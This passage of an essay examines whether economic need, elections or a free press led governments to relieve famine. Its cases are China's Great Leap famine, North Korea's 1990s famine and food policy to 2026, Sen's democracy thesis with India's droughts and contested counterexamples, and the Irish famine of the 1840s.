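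Starvation had also begun to reduce the harvest. By 1960 many peasants were too weak to farm properly, and they had eaten seed and unripe crops. Meng and colleagues say the government sent workers back to the countryside partly to rebuild the rural labor force and prevent output from falling further. This is evidence that the state's dependence on farm labor had some effect, but only after the deaths had made that labor scarce. The policy also left the state fewer people to feed in the cities, so we cannot tell how much the need for farm workers contributed.

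Pressure from other leaders is harder to date. Ó Gráda reports that Mao was under pressure from critics of the Leap in October 1960, when he ordered a million workers in Gansu province to move from industry to farming. Liu became a fierce critic only after visiting his home village in April 1961, when the retreat was well under way. According to Asia Sentinel's *China's Great Famine and its impact on Chinese Politics* (2012), Liu was still pressing the Central Committee for a frank account of the difficulties in May 1962, although Mao had asked participants not to paint a uniformly bleak picture. Pressure from other leaders probably deepened the retreat and made it harder to reverse, but there is less evidence that it started the retreat.

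The leaders also had some reason to fear unrest. Hungry people raided granaries, and between September 1960 and late January 1961 the Ministry of Public Security received reports of 30,000 train robberies by groups in 23 provinces. Mao's remark about taking a third of the grain shows he had considered how much peasants would tolerate. After the famine, the government blamed bad weather and corrupt officials and let peasants punish local leaders to keep its support in the countryside. But the revolts Bernstein describes clustered around December 1958, and the state took more grain the following year. Crime and riots may have worried the leaders in 1960, but no document in his account links a concession to this unrest.

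Some leaders did care about the dying. Mao's concern over Yunnan in 1958 seems to have been genuine, but it did not stop him from reviving the Leap. Liu turned against the Leap after seeing his home village, when most of the deaths had already occurred.

The best evidence of wider concern comes from the home districts of the party elite. In Kung and Zhou's study of 265 prefectures and 181 Central Committee members, each additional member born in a prefecture was associated with about 46,500 fewer excess deaths there. In Henan, the members' home counties had to deliver as much grain as others, but the state sold more grain back to them afterwards. Xi Zhongxun, the father of China's current leader, reportedly asked Shaanxi's provincial government to send relief to his home county.

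Kung and Zhou attribute this favoritism to compassion, because most members had left home young and did not govern the places they helped. The members may also have wanted to protect relatives or their own reputation at home. Members close to Liu Shaoqi and Deng Xiaoping, who was then the party's general secretary, came from prefectures with more deaths. Kung and Zhou suspect that these members avoided helping their home prefectures because Mao's supporters could have used such help against Liu and Deng.

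## What did North Korea do for people its economy could no longer use?

Most victims of the Soviet and Chinese famines grew the grain their governments depended on. In North Korea in the 1990s, hunger seems to have been worst among factory workers and miners, many of whom had almost no work left.

The Soviet Union and China supplied North Korea with cheap oil, food and equipment for decades, but most of this support ended in the early 1990s. Kim reports in *The Demographic Impacts of Prolonged Famine in North Korea* that the loss of oil paralyzed factories, transport and electricity supplies, and that national income fell by 46 percent between 1990 and 1998. Employers cut wages or stopped paying them. The state now lost little output when a factory worker died, so of the three main cases, this one comes closest to a ruler who does not need people's labor.

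The comparison with AI is imperfect, because nothing had replaced what the workers used to produce. The government depended on them less, but it was also poor, so it is often hard to tell whether it refused to help or was unable to.

### The people the state still needed

Farming employed about a third of the population, and the country could not import enough grain to do without its farmers. The government also needed soldiers. Haggard and Noland (2007) write in *Famine in North Korea* that the country had an army of about a million and was the world's most militarized society by share of people in the military.

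The state needed farmers, but it did not give them more food for that reason. According to *The Politics of Famine in North Korea* (Natsios 1999), the government cut the grain allowance of farm families in 1995 from 167 to 107 kilograms per person per year, less than 300 grams a day. Natsios, a former head of American disaster relief, considers this too little to live on. Farmers responded by secretly harvesting grain early and hiding it. In the autumn of 1996, United Nations agencies found that half of the corn harvest, nearly 1.3 million tons, was missing. The government sent soldiers to guard the fields, but the soldiers were hungry too and took bribes to let the farmers continue.

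The state also tried incentives. In January 1996 it introduced a system that let farmers keep whatever they grew beyond a fixed quota (Lee 2005, *The DPRK Famine of 1994-2000*). The state needed farmers' work, and that need changed food policy in their favor. But state media put that year's harvest at only 2.5 million tons, the lowest since 1948, though this figure probably leaves out some hidden grain. According to Natsios, people in the countryside were eating relatively well by 1998. They seem to have survived mainly because they lived next to the grain and the state could no longer stop them from taking it.

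Soldiers did only somewhat better. The government gave the army priority, but Feffer's *North Korea and the International Politics of Famine* (2006) notes that ordinary soldiers went hungry and plundered civilians' food.

### Who received rations

Townspeople bought their grain from the public distribution system at heavily subsidized prices. Rules from 1955 allowed a worker in heavy industry 900 grams a day, an office worker 700 and a child 300. Natsios describes the system as a way of paying the workforce rather than a social service, though it also fed people who did not work.

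The government sorted citizens by political loyalty, which it judged partly by what their parents and grandparents had done. Haggard and Noland estimate that it considered about a quarter of the population reliable, with a core elite of perhaps 200,000. Feffer cites defectors who said that rations depended on age and occupation, not loyalty. Loyalty could still have affected rations indirectly, because the state considered family background when it assigned jobs and decided who could live in Pyongyang, the capital.

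According to Lee, rations shrank long before the famine. From 1973 the government withheld four days' grain a month for war reserves. It cut rations by another 10 percent in 1987. In 1992 it cut adults' rations by 10 percent more, except for soldiers and workers in heavy industry. An office worker's official ration was then 492 grams a day, but by 1994 many people received far less than their official ration.

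That year the government stopped rations in four eastern provinces (North Hamgyong, South Hamgyong, Ryanggang and Kangwon) and blocked food shipments to them from other regions. Natsios bases this account on interviews with defectors, refugees, merchants and UN staff. In January 1996 the government announced that it would suspend rations until May and execute anyone who stole food. Natsios believes that it then supplied food selectively to Pyongyang, critical industries and party officials, and left other people to rely on markets. In January 1998 it told families to feed themselves. In a Johns Hopkins University survey of 440 refugees from North Hamgyong, cited by Natsios, the share who relied mainly on state rations fell from 61 percent in 1994 to 6 percent in 1997.

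### Did the government sacrifice the northeast?

Natsios calls the government's treatment of the eastern provinces "triage", the medical term for deciding which patients to treat first. In his view, the government abandoned the provinces because they mattered less to its survival than the west did.

Feffer doubts that the government starved the northeast deliberately, because the region had important mines and was a stronghold of the ruling party. It had always needed food from other regions, and when the central government had no surplus left, each province had to manage alone. But he finds it hard to explain why the authorities at first resisted foreign aid for the area. The World Food Programme, the UN's food aid agency, reached the east coast only in 1997 and 1998. The east coast had about a third of the population but received only a fifth of the agency's aid. The political scientist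 Wonhyuk Lim suggests that the government did not want foreigners to see the worst of the famine.

Feffer relies too heavily on the mines and factories, which gave the government a reason to feed their workers only if they were still running. But there is also evidence against Natsios. A South Korean charity that interviewed 1,679 refugees found similar death rates in counties across the country, except in Pyongyang, where the rate was a third lower. If the state had abandoned only the northeast, death rates should have been higher there. However, the refugees may not have been typical of their home counties, and surveys of children did find the worst malnutrition in the northeast. The evidence that the government protected Pyongyang is therefore stronger than the evidence that it deliberately sacrificed the northeast.

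Party membership offered little protection. A senior official told Hwang Jang-yop, a party ideologist who defected in 1997, that 50,000 of the 500,000 people who starved in 1995 were party officials. By that count, party officials made up 10 percent of the deaths, compared with an estimated 10 to 15 percent of the population. The government seems to have protected a group much smaller than the party, as selectorate theory would predict.

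According to an aid worker's 2001 newspaper article, which Feffer mentions, Kim Jong Il said in a 1996 speech that only 30 percent of the population needed to survive to rebuild the country. Such a remark would closely match the earlier worked example of a ruler who feeds only the workers he needs. But the claim is secondhand, and the selective rations are better evidence of the government's priorities.

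### How many people died?

The figure of 2 to 3 million deaths spread in the late 1990s, before any census could test it. Hwang put the toll at 2.5 million, based on what the official had told him and on his own estimate for 1997. Natsios reached a similar figure from the Johns Hopkins survey, which estimated that 245,000 of North Hamgyong's 2 million people may have starved. He applied this 12 percent death rate to the 20 million North Koreans who were not soldiers and did not live in Pyongyang. But the people interviewed for the survey had fled to China, so their families had probably suffered more than most. The survey's researchers were themselves reluctant to apply their results to the whole province.

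In *The North Korean Famine and Its Demographic Impact*, Goodkind and West (2001) instead used indirect evidence, which, as Kim explains, combined a 1998 survey of children's nutrition with the pattern of deaths in China's famine. They estimated 600,000 to 1 million deaths, or 3 to 5 percent of the population, the same range that Haggard and Noland give.

The 2008 census allowed Spoorenberg and Schwekendiek (2012), as well as Kim, to estimate excess deaths by comparing the surviving population with that of 1993.

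| Estimate | Excess deaths | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hwang | 2.5 million from 1995 | An official's remarks and his own estimate |
| Natsios | 2 to 3 million in 1994-98 | Mainly refugee surveys and Hwang's figures |
| Goodkind and West | 600,000 to 1 million in 1996-2000 | Child nutrition and the Chinese famine |
| Kim | 336,000 in 1996-2000; 482,000 in 1994-2005 | The 1993 and 2008 censuses |
| Spoorenberg and Schwekendiek | 240,000 to 420,000 | Population reconstruction from census and other data |

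The census estimates are the most credible because they cover the whole country rather than just the families of people who fled. But they still depend on government figures. The 1993 census left 691,000 people, mostly men, out of its age tables, so Kim had to correct for them. Estimates also depend on which deaths are counted. Spoorenberg and Schwekendiek attribute 600,000 to 850,000 deaths to the wider decline in living conditions between 1993 and 2008.

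In Kim's reconstruction, excess deaths rose from 8,000 in 1994 to a peak of 88,000 in 1997 and were still 30,000 in 2002. Kim calls it a famine "in slow motion". The government therefore had years to respond.

### Could the government have prevented it?

The official explanation for the famine blames floods, drought and hostile foreign powers, and indirectly the loss of trade with Russia and China. Haggard and Noland reply that food production was falling well before the floods of 1995. The loss of cheap imports was also permanent, so the government needed to earn or save enough foreign currency to buy food. Haggard and Noland argue that it was slow to do this and, until the floods, slow to react to signs of famine.

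Lee's chronology partly supports them. Grain imports nearly tripled in 1987 and passed a million tons a year in the early 1990s, so the government did respond to the first shortages. But in January 1994 a spokesman called foreign reports of hunger "wicked deception", and rations stopped in the northeast that year. The government asked South Korea and Japan for food in May 1995, before the floods, and made a general appeal in August.

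Feffer rejects the charge of "culpable slowness". He points out that North Korea first sought international aid around 1990 and the World Food Programme visited in 1991 but found no need for relief. He suspects that the government wanted the food but could not admit how badly people were living. In his account, foreign donors were slow, taking two years to respond to later appeals on a significant scale. He attributes the famine to a long-standing policy of growing all the country's food at home, which required large amounts of fertilizer and fuel and failed when energy became expensive.

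The floods worsened the shortage, destroying 1.2 million tons of grain by the government's estimate. But Natsios, citing a UN assessment, attributes only 15 to 20 percent of the food deficit to the floods and droughts of those years. The loss of trade explains more of the deficit, though neither trade nor weather explains why the government denied in 1994 that people were hungry, when an appeal then might have brought food sooner.

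Haggard and Noland also criticize the government for failing to buy food during the worst of the crisis. Commercial food imports fell in the mid-1990s and again from 1998, when aid was arriving. Lim replies that planners saw no need to import a surplus once they had aid, and that there is no evidence they meant to starve anyone. The first fall may also have reflected poverty, since all imports were shrinking. But Lim's explanation implies that aid partly replaced food the state would otherwise have bought, so donations added less to the food supply than their volume suggests. The government kept spending heavily on the army and on monuments to its leaders. Even if it did not want people to die, it could still have valued their survival less than these other uses of money.

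### Where did the aid go?

Between 1995 and 1998 foreign donors sent about 2.2 million tons of grain, roughly 14 percent of what the country consumed. Haggard and Noland estimate that 30 percent or more of the aid went to the military and political elite, to other people it was not meant for, and to markets.

Feffer questions the evidence for such claims. An earlier report by Haggard and Noland had mentioned diversion rates as high as 50 percent, citing the South Korean charity Good Friends. The charity, citing a single eyewitness, had said that 30 percent went to the army, 10 percent to munitions workers and 10 percent to the staff of holiday houses named after Kim Il Sung. The figure also included Chinese aid, which came without conditions, so giving it to soldiers broke no agreement. Noland replied that he had also interviewed several aid organizations, but their identities are confidential,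 so nobody else can check what they told him.

Richard Ragan, the World Food Programme's director in North Korea, was confident that most of its food had reached the right people. His staff made 300 to 500 monitoring visits a month, and he noted that losses of about 10 percent are common in food aid everywhere. But the authorities did not allow random inspections and generally barred Korean speakers from the monitoring teams. In March 2005 they still kept monitors out of 45 of 303 counties. So nobody has a reliable estimate of how much aid officials diverted, and the figure of 30 percent is an informed guess.

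Even perfect monitoring would not show who gained from the aid. If foreign grain fed the children in a town, the state could send the local harvest to the army. But some diverted food still reached hungry people. Natsios heard from refugees that officials sold donated grain in the markets, and that market prices fell by 25 to 35 percent between March and September 1998, when they would normally have risen. The lower prices helped only families who could sell something to buy food.

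### Markets, reform and the reversal of 2005

The state probably helped people most by letting them find their own food, which used none of its grain. Officials had let factory workers farm small plots since 1987 and tolerated illegal grain sales. In 1995 they lifted most restrictions on farmers' private plots and allowed local governments to import food.

Kim Jong Il called the markets unsocialist. According to a defector whom Natsios interviewed, Kim ordered them closed after his father's death in 1994 but withdrew the order because of unrest in the towns. This would be a clear example of a ruler yielding to people whose work he did not need, but it depends on one person's account. A South Korean government study later counted 300 to 350 markets and estimated that people got 60 to 70 percent of their food there. A kilogram of corn, too little to feed a family for a day, cost an average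 industrial worker's monthly wage.

The government was less willing to let people travel in search of food. In September 1997 Kim ordered every county to set up a camp for people caught away from home without a permit. He accepted foreign aid, but that June he had called it "a noose of plunder and subjugation".

In July 2002 the government went further and raised official prices and wages towards market levels. Haggard and Noland consider these reforms wide-ranging but flawed. The reforms did not restore steady growth, and the inflation that followed hurt families without foreign currency or a secure food supply.

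The government soon tried to take back control of grain distribution. According to Haggard and Noland's *Famine in North Korea Redux?* (2008), it decided in August 2005, after better harvests and generous aid, to ban private trade in grain and restore rationing from October 1. It seized more grain in the countryside than its own rules allowed and threatened to expel the World Food Programme. But the ration centers could not supply enough food, the markets returned, and officials quietly dropped the policy.

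The timing suggests that the government had tolerated the markets because it could not feed people itself. If it had allowed them out of concern for the hungry, a good harvest would not have been a reason to ban them. In terms of the earlier inequality, private trade saved lives without requiring grain from the government, but the government apparently counted its loss of control over people as a separate downside.

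Haggard and Noland found that by 2008 North Korea had less grain than it needed for the first time since the famine, and people were again dying of hunger. Floods and high world prices contributed, as did the missile and nuclear tests of 2006, after which South Korea suspended its fertilizer shipments.

### Food policy since 2020

In 2020 the government closed the border because of COVID-19. Human Rights Watch found that the collapse of trade and movement that followed increased people's suffering. Refugees told the UN human rights office (OHCHR) that people died of hunger between 2021 and 2023, and that there were severe food shortages even in Pyongyang. OHCHR's *Situation of human rights in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2025) gives no estimate of how many died.

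During these years the government renewed its campaign against private trade. According to OHCHR, the government tolerated the markets until 2020, then labelled private commerce "anti-socialist behaviour". Korea Daily's *North Koreans say soaring rice prices ‘scarier than U.S. weapons’* reports that legal changes in 2022 restricted rice sales to state shops. The markets remain, though. 38 North's *Beyond State Control* (2025) cites a count of 414 official markets in 2022 and attributes the crackdown to the government's wish to keep out foreign information, collect revenue and watch people more closely.

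The state has not gone back to feeding everyone. According to OHCHR, over the past decade only select groups such as soldiers, senior officials and disabled veterans received rations. Other people have to buy their grain, and the restrictions on trade make it harder for them to earn the money. All men and unmarried women outside the army must still work at state workplaces. Many of these stood idle or ran far below capacity for lack of electricity and materials, which OHCHR blames on sanctions. Employees often pay for permission to stay away and earn a living elsewhere. The government punishes absence even from idle factories, most likely because it wants to control where people are.

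ASIAPRESS's *North Korea's Economy Seen Through a Large-Scale Price Survey (4)* (2026) found that in May 2026 a month's pay in four northern locations bought only one or two kilograms of white rice. *North Korean wage hike driving elevated rice prices, won devaluation* (Chung, 2026) describes a study by Lim Song, an economist at South Korea's central bank, that attributes the rise in rice prices to increases in state wages. Experts cited by Korea Daily blame the state's tighter control of grain sales. Both may have contributed, since the wage increases put more money into circulation and the restrictions probably reduced the supply of rice in the markets.

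The state shops have recently become more reliable. Daily NK (2026) reports that they now sell grain about twice a month and give poorer people another source of food, though mostly corn. Analysts credit a better harvest, which South Korea estimates at 4.9 million tons in 2025, rather than a better system. Officials still enforce the grain monopoly unevenly. ASIAPRESS reports that they punish farmers for private deals of 15 kilograms or more but overlook small sales by market traders.

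Harvest prospects for 2026 are generally good despite a severe spring drought, according to FAO's *Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2026). The UN currently estimates that 10.7 million people, over 40 percent of the population, are undernourished and that 18 percent of young children are stunted, or too short for their age because of long-term malnutrition. The World Food Programme's *Democratic People's Republic of Korea* page gave the same figures in 2024, so they are not new measurements. In the 1998 survey, 62 percent of young children were stunted. Much of the improvement came while the government tolerated the markets. Smith (2016) found that by the mid-2010s severe wasting, a sign of acute hunger, was less common than in other low-income countries.

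## Do elections prevent famine?

The rulers of the Soviet Union, China and North Korea did not have to face voters after letting people starve, and Sen believes this is a large part of why so many died. In *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999), he wrote that no "substantial famine" had ever occurred in an "independent and democratic country with a relatively free press". He had made much the same argument in a 1982 essay in The New York Review of Books, which compared India's record since independence with China's.

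### Why an elected government might fear a famine

Famines do not kill rulers, so a ruler whom nobody can remove may lose little by letting a famine continue. Elections give opposition parties a chance to use the deaths against the government. A free press informs both voters and the government about what is happening. Drèze and Sen (1989), in *Hunger and Public Action*, cite Bernstein's finding that in 1959-60 China's leaders thought they had 100 million tons more grain than they did. No newspaper or opposition party was free to contradict the inflated harvest reports.

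In a 2008 lecture to India's parliament, Sen pointed out that a famine usually threatens less than 10 percent of a country's people, so a government could lose all their votes and survive. In his view, famine is politically dangerous because journalists and opposition politicians turn the rest of the public against the government.

Sen's explanation therefore works only if people who are not starving care about those who are, or at least think badly of a government that lets them die. In the earlier inequality, elections raise *p*, the added risk of losing power with each death, only if these other voters mind the deaths.

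Relief also costs little relative to a country's economy. Daniel (2005) reconstructs the arithmetic in *Sen on famines and democracy*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber. The poorest tenth of a population may account for as little as 3 percent of national income. Famine cuts their consumption, but not to zero, so a government might restore it with about 1.5 percent of national income.

### India's record

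India's last great famine, in Bengal in 1943, happened under British rule. Since independence in 1947 the country has had severe droughts but no famine on that scale. According to Drèze and Sen, food consumption per head stayed almost constant for the next forty years, so more food does not explain the change.

Part of India's progress against famine came before democracy, although Sen writes that famines "disappeared suddenly" with multiparty democracy and a free press. In the 1880s the British administration began drawing up Famine Codes, under which local officials were to offer paid work at a subsistence wage, and free relief to people who could not work. Famines became less frequent in the first half of the twentieth century, when food production per head was falling and Indians could not vote the British out.

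But officials could ignore the codes. In 1943 the governor of Bengal told the viceroy that he had not declared a famine because the codes would then have required him to provide relief. Drèze and Sen conclude that India needed both a relief system and political pressure to make governments use it, and that independence supplied the pressure.

Elections did much less to reduce ordinary hunger. Drèze and Sen compare death rates in the mid-1980s, which were 12 per thousand in India and 7 per thousand in China. In India's population of 781 million, the difference came to 3.9 million extra deaths a year. At that rate, India had more extra deaths every eight years than China had in its famine, even by the highest estimate they cite, 29.5 million. By the more recent estimate of 45 million, India would take nearly twelve years to reach the famine's toll.

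The 3.9 million figure includes deaths from every cause, not just hunger. China also had twice as many doctors per person, and its official death rates are uncertain. Even so, the comparison shows how many lives a government can fail to save while preventing famine.

Sen's explanation is that starvation makes news and permanent malnutrition does not. In his 1982 essay he estimated that at least a third of India's rural population regularly went hungry, but this caused no market panic or sudden mass death. Twenty years later, *Does Democracy Avert Famine?* (Massing, 2003) described families in Rajasthan and Orissa eating bark and grass. Thousands of people may already have died, even though the government held a surplus of more than 50 million tons of grain, about 50 kilograms for every person in India.

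### Six hard cases

Critics of Sen have proposed several famines as counterexamples. These famines, and the droughts that India reportedly handled well, are harder to classify than his claim suggests.

| Case | Was it a democracy? | Was it a famine? | Excess deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bihar, India, 1966-67 | Yes | Disputed, though the state declared one | Unknown |
| Maharashtra, India, 1970-73 | Yes | Usually considered a prevented famine | Disputed; perhaps 130,000 |
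| Bangladesh, 1974 | Doubtful | Yes | About 1.5 million |
| Sudan, 1986-88 | Yes, but with southerners underrepresented | Yes | About 250,000 in 1988 |
| Malawi, 2002 | Yes, though a fragile one | Yes, but small | Fewer than 1,000 |
| Niger, 2005 | Yes, by most accounts | Disputed | No agreed figure |

*Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention* (Myhrvold-Hanssen, 2003) argues that Bihar had a famine by Sen's own criteria. Sen described famine as a sudden collapse in food consumption that affects some groups far more than others. One survey found that people in the worst areas of Bihar were eating about 1,450 calories a day, against a normal requirement of roughly 2,450. Farm laborers there ate 1,210, while farmers with land ate 1,840.

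The evidence on deaths is weaker. Myhrvold-Hanssen cites an official death rate of 13.9 per thousand in 1967, against a normal rate of about 10. In a state of more than 50 million people, that would mean about 200,000 extra deaths. But Bihar's annual death rates are almost useless because the figures behind them changed abruptly from year to year. Registered infant mortality also did not clearly rise in 1966 or 1967. People in Bihar were certainly very hungry, but nobody has shown that they died in large numbers.

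Bihar is better evidence against Sen's account of how elected governments behave. The state government avoided declaring a famine before an election, and its successor declared one only on April 20, 1967. India also restricted private grain trade between states, partly so that the government could more easily buy grain where there was a surplus. In August 1967 rice cost 288 rupees per 100 kilograms in Bihar and less than 90 in Punjab. Traders could have made large profits by taking grain to Bihar, but the restrictions kept most of it out.

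The drought in Maharashtra was at least as bad. Drèze and Sen report that in 1972-73 the state produced only 51 kilograms of cereals per person, less than a third of what Indians normally ate in a year. The state government responded with public works that provided almost a billion days of paid employment in twelve months. In most of the villages surveyed in the worst districts, relief wages made up more than half of total income.

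The shortage fell much more evenly than in Bihar. Compared with 1967-68, farm laborers ate 21 percent less cereal and large farmers 18 percent less. The government had again restricted grain trade between states, and its success depended partly on traders breaking those restrictions. They brought in large amounts of grain because laborers with relief wages could pay for it. Drèze and Sen calculate that if officials had enforced the restrictions, cereal consumption in the state could have fallen by as much as 40 percent.

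They see little sign that mortality rose, but if Dyson and Maharatna's estimate is right, the drought was deadlier than most of the famines in Plümper and Neumayer's data.

**Bangladesh and Sudan.** Bangladesh had a famine in 1974, a year after a multiparty election, but it was moving towards one-party rule, and Plümper and Neumayer class it as an autocracy. Sudan is a more serious problem for Sen's claim because it had competitive elections and a free press when famine struck the south during the civil war. According to Myhrvold-Hanssen, southerners had too few seats in the National Assembly, and the press largely ignored them. Northern voters had little sympathy for people in a region at war with their government, so the deaths did the government little political damage. Sudan contradicts Sen's general claim but fits his explanation, which depends on voters outside the famine caring about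 its victims.

The elected governments of Malawi and Niger failed to prevent crises that many people called famines, and Niger's president publicly denied reports of hunger. But both crises were small by historical standards. Ó Gráda notes that the famine in Malawi killed fewer than a thousand people, and that Niger's was insignificant beside the famine of 1931, when the country lost up to a third of its population under French rule. Democracy may have limited the deaths, but foreign aid and better medicine may have done so too.

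### Can anything refute the claim?

Sen's wording leaves several ways to exclude a counterexample. Ireland in the 1840s and Bengal in 1943 were not independent, Malawi's famine was not "substantial", and one can say that Bangladesh was not really democratic. In *Development as Freedom* (1999), Sen limited the claim to a "functioning democracy". If letting people starve is proof that a democracy is not functioning, no famine can disprove the claim.

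Daniel calls Sen's claim "cunningly constructed so as to have no counterexamples". He points out that *Development as Freedom* includes Zimbabwe among the poor democracies that had avoided famine, although Robert Mugabe's party had little competition. Sen can count Zimbabwe as a success by defining democracy broadly, but if it had a famine, he could switch to a narrower definition that excludes it.

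The word "famine" is just as flexible. Daniel takes Sen's use of it to mean mass death from starvation itself, and so concludes that Zimbabwe had no famine even when its economy collapsed and mortality rose sharply. This definition would exclude many undisputed famines in which infections killed most of the victims. Daniel also counts Malawi's food crisis of 2002-03 as an averted famine, whereas Ó Gráda says there was a famine there in 2002.

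A fair test would decide in advance how many deaths count as a famine, and would classify each government as democratic or not before the crisis. Plümper and Neumayer's data come close to this, and nine of their 35 famines happened in democracies. So Sen's claim that democracies never have famines is false if the definitions are fixed in advance. Democracy may still make famines rarer or less deadly.

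### Do democracies have fewer famine deaths?

Plümper and Neumayer linked political rights to fewer famine deaths. The same link appears in data on 102 low- and middle-income countries from 1972 to 2006 (2,905 country-years), and it remains after controlling for the share of people affected, civil conflict and the food supply. Average calories available per person had no consistent relationship with famine deaths, which supports Sen's view that total food supply is a poor guide to who starves.

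This is only partly independent confirmation, because most of the death tolls come from the same disaster database that Plümper and Neumayer used. Researchers using other measures of famine and a different statistical model find no consistent correlation between democracy and whether a famine occurs at all. Democracies may have as many food crises as other countries but keep more people alive. With so few famines to compare, the results could also differ because of how researchers classified a handful of cases.

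Competent administration may explain some of democracy's apparent effect. In the years between 1996 and 2006 that have ratings, less corrupt and more effective governments had fewer famine deaths, among both democracies and autocracies. These comparisons use fewer than 500 country-years, so they are less reliable.

Wealth could produce the same correlation, because rich countries are more often democratic and can afford to import food whoever governs them. The 102-country comparison leaves rich countries out, and Plümper and Neumayer adjust for income, but countries with the same income can still differ in their roads, clinics and grain reserves. India is also large enough that a drought seldom hits the whole country at once, so Maharashtra could draw on money and grain from other states, while Niger had to rely on help from abroad.

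Famine may also cause autocracy. Governments in a famine may silence newspapers or cancel elections, and researchers who use ratings from the end of the crisis would then blame the deaths on autocracy. Bangladesh became a one-party state in 1975, soon after its famine. Using ratings from before the crisis would solve this problem, but it would not account for wars, which can both stop elections and destroy harvests.

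Comparing regions within one country avoids many of these difficulties, because the regions share a constitution and a national government. The best of these comparisons, covered in the next section, are about newspapers and relief in the Indian states.

### Did India need the people it saved?

India's drought relief also helps to separate the effect of votes from that of economic leverage. The landless laborers of Maharashtra had many votes but no grain for the state to take, and the drought had left employers with little work for them. Landowners would need laborers again when the rains returned, but they could probably have managed with fewer, since many laborers could not find steady work even in ordinary years.

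Drèze and Sen show that the share of people employed on relief works was highest in the districts where crops had failed worst. Farmers there had the least work to offer, so if the government had been protecting useful workers, we would expect it to favor other districts, where their work was still in demand. But a government thinking only of later harvests might also have favored the worst-hit districts, since laborers there were in the greatest danger. The pattern therefore shows that relief followed need, but does not fully explain why.

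The government's rule that people work for their relief began as a way of choosing whom to help, so it doesn't show that the government wanted their labor. The Famine Commission of 1880 reasoned that officials could not investigate millions of applicants, and that only people in real need would do hard work for a subsistence wage.

Free relief is a better test, because it went to people who could not work. Drèze and Sen list the 26 people who received it in three villages in Gujarat during the drought of 1987. Most were elderly and widowed, and others were blind, disabled or mentally ill. Only one, a widow whose father seemed well off, appeared not to need help. The state could expect almost no output from these people then or later, so a need for their labor cannot explain why it fed them. But it did not feed everyone like them, because only about half the villages in the area had free relief.

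A strike in Maharashtra shows that people can have power over a government that does not need their work. In May 1973, 1.5 million laborers on the relief works went on strike and won a wage increase. Strikers usually win by withholding something their employer wants, but the government had created this work for the laborers' benefit, so their power probably came from the disorder and embarrassment they could cause. One laborer said the authorities would let them die if they thought the laborers would not "make a noise about it". People also marched and picketed to demand relief, and members of the state legislature asked 696 questions about the drought that year.

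India's record on ordinary hunger is also evidence against the idea that governments prevent famine because they need people's labor. Malnutrition weakens workers every year, so a government that mainly wanted their output would have had a strong reason to end it. Indian governments tolerated malnutrition but acted against famine, which could drive them from power.

Fear of voters may not have been the only motive. Sen also wrote in The New York Review of Books that the "moral and political consciousness" of India's elite did not permit a major famine. Politicians who cared about the starving would often have done the same things as those who cared only about the next election. The relief of 26 powerless villagers in Gujarat seems to have come more from a rule or a sense of duty than from a calculation about votes, although elections may have helped keep the rule in force.

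### Did the vote itself come from economic leverage?

Someone who believes that economic leverage ultimately protects people can accept all this and ask how poor people got the vote. On this view, rulers extended it because they needed workers who could strike and soldiers who could refuse to fight. Britain gave almost all men the vote in 1918, after conscripting millions of them for the First World War. India's nationalist leaders needed mass support against the British and could hardly deny the vote afterwards to the people who had provided it. If so, the laborers of Maharashtra were protected by a vote that other people's leverage had won for them, and that protection might not last if the leverage disappeared.

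India fits this argument only in part. The constitution of 1950 gave the vote to all adults at once. It also reserved seats in parliament for the castes that Hindus had treated as "untouchable", many of whose members were landless and could not have forced anyone to include them. Leverage may explain why the independence movement as a whole succeeded, but not why the new rulers extended its gains to the weakest.

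The reasons people keep the vote may also differ from the reasons they got it. A party that wins with the support of poor voters has a reason to defend their right to vote, whatever their work is worth. But a government with enough money and loyal soldiers may find it easier to cancel elections if voters cannot strike.

Separating the two views requires evidence about people who lose their economic value but keep their votes. Machines have replaced farm laborers in some regions, while landowners in others still depend on laborers. If votes protect people by themselves, we would expect governments to provide as much relief in the mechanized regions as in the others when droughts are equally severe and elections equally close. If votes protect only people who also have economic leverage, we would expect relief in the mechanized regions to shrink over time, or governments to start making it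 harder for the displaced laborers to vote.

Researchers could also compare countries where workers or soldiers forced their rulers to extend the vote with countries where an outside power introduced it. If relief depends on leverage, voters in the second group should get less of it, even when their elections are just as free.

The treatment of old and disabled people in Gujarat is the nearest thing to evidence from India's droughts that votes alone can protect people. They had votes but no economic value, and the state fed many of them. However, they were a small minority among voters whose work the country still needed, and feeding them cost very little.

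## Does a free press help people who have no vote?

India has had both newspapers and elections since independence, so its record cannot be used to separate their effects. Two earlier famines under British rule, in Ireland in the 1840s and in Bengal in 1943, provide better evidence about newspapers alone. Newspapers reported the deaths, but few of the starving could vote, and ministers in London made the final decisions about money and ships.

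### Ireland, 1845-52

A potato disease destroyed about a third of Ireland's crop in 1845 and nearly all of it in 1846. By 1852 about a million people had died and at least as many had emigrated. Ireland was then part of the United Kingdom and elected 105 of the 658 members of the House of Commons, but property rules restricted the vote to a small minority.

British readers knew about the famine. On December 24, 1846, *The Times* printed a letter from Nicholas Cummins, a magistrate from Cork, who had found starving families near Skibbereen and at first thought they were dead. In February 1847 the *Illustrated London News* published drawings of the same district by the artist James Mahony. A new charity, the British Relief Association, raised about £470,000.

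Until then the government had relied mainly on public works, which often paid too little to feed a family. In January 1847 ministers announced that they would provide free food instead, though the works still employed more than 700,000 people in March. On July 3 the soup kitchens gave out just over three million rations, enough for more than a third of the population, and deaths fell that summer. The kitchens cost about £1.7 million in all, much less than the works. Parliament had paid slave owners £20 million in compensation in the 1830s, so the state could afford to keep the kitchens open.

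The announcement came a month after Cummins's letter, but the timing is weak evidence that the press caused it. Officials had been sending their own reports of starvation since the autumn, and the works were expensive and visibly failing.

The government closed the kitchens between August and October 1847. It had intended them to last only until the harvest, and the disease spared that year's potatoes. But hungry people had eaten their seed potatoes, so they had planted less than a fifth of the usual area. Ministers also believed that free food made people dependent and that Irish landowners should pay for the Irish poor. Changing course became harder after a general election that summer strengthened the opponents of spending and a financial crisis hit Britain in the autumn. Public sympathy was fading too. An appeal in the Queen's name had raised about £170,000 early in the year, but a second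 in October raised only about £30,000.

From then on, relief came mainly from local property taxes and workhouses. Under the "quarter-acre clause", anyone who occupied more than a quarter of an acre had to give up land to receive relief, though from 1848 officials could help the wives and children of men who refused.

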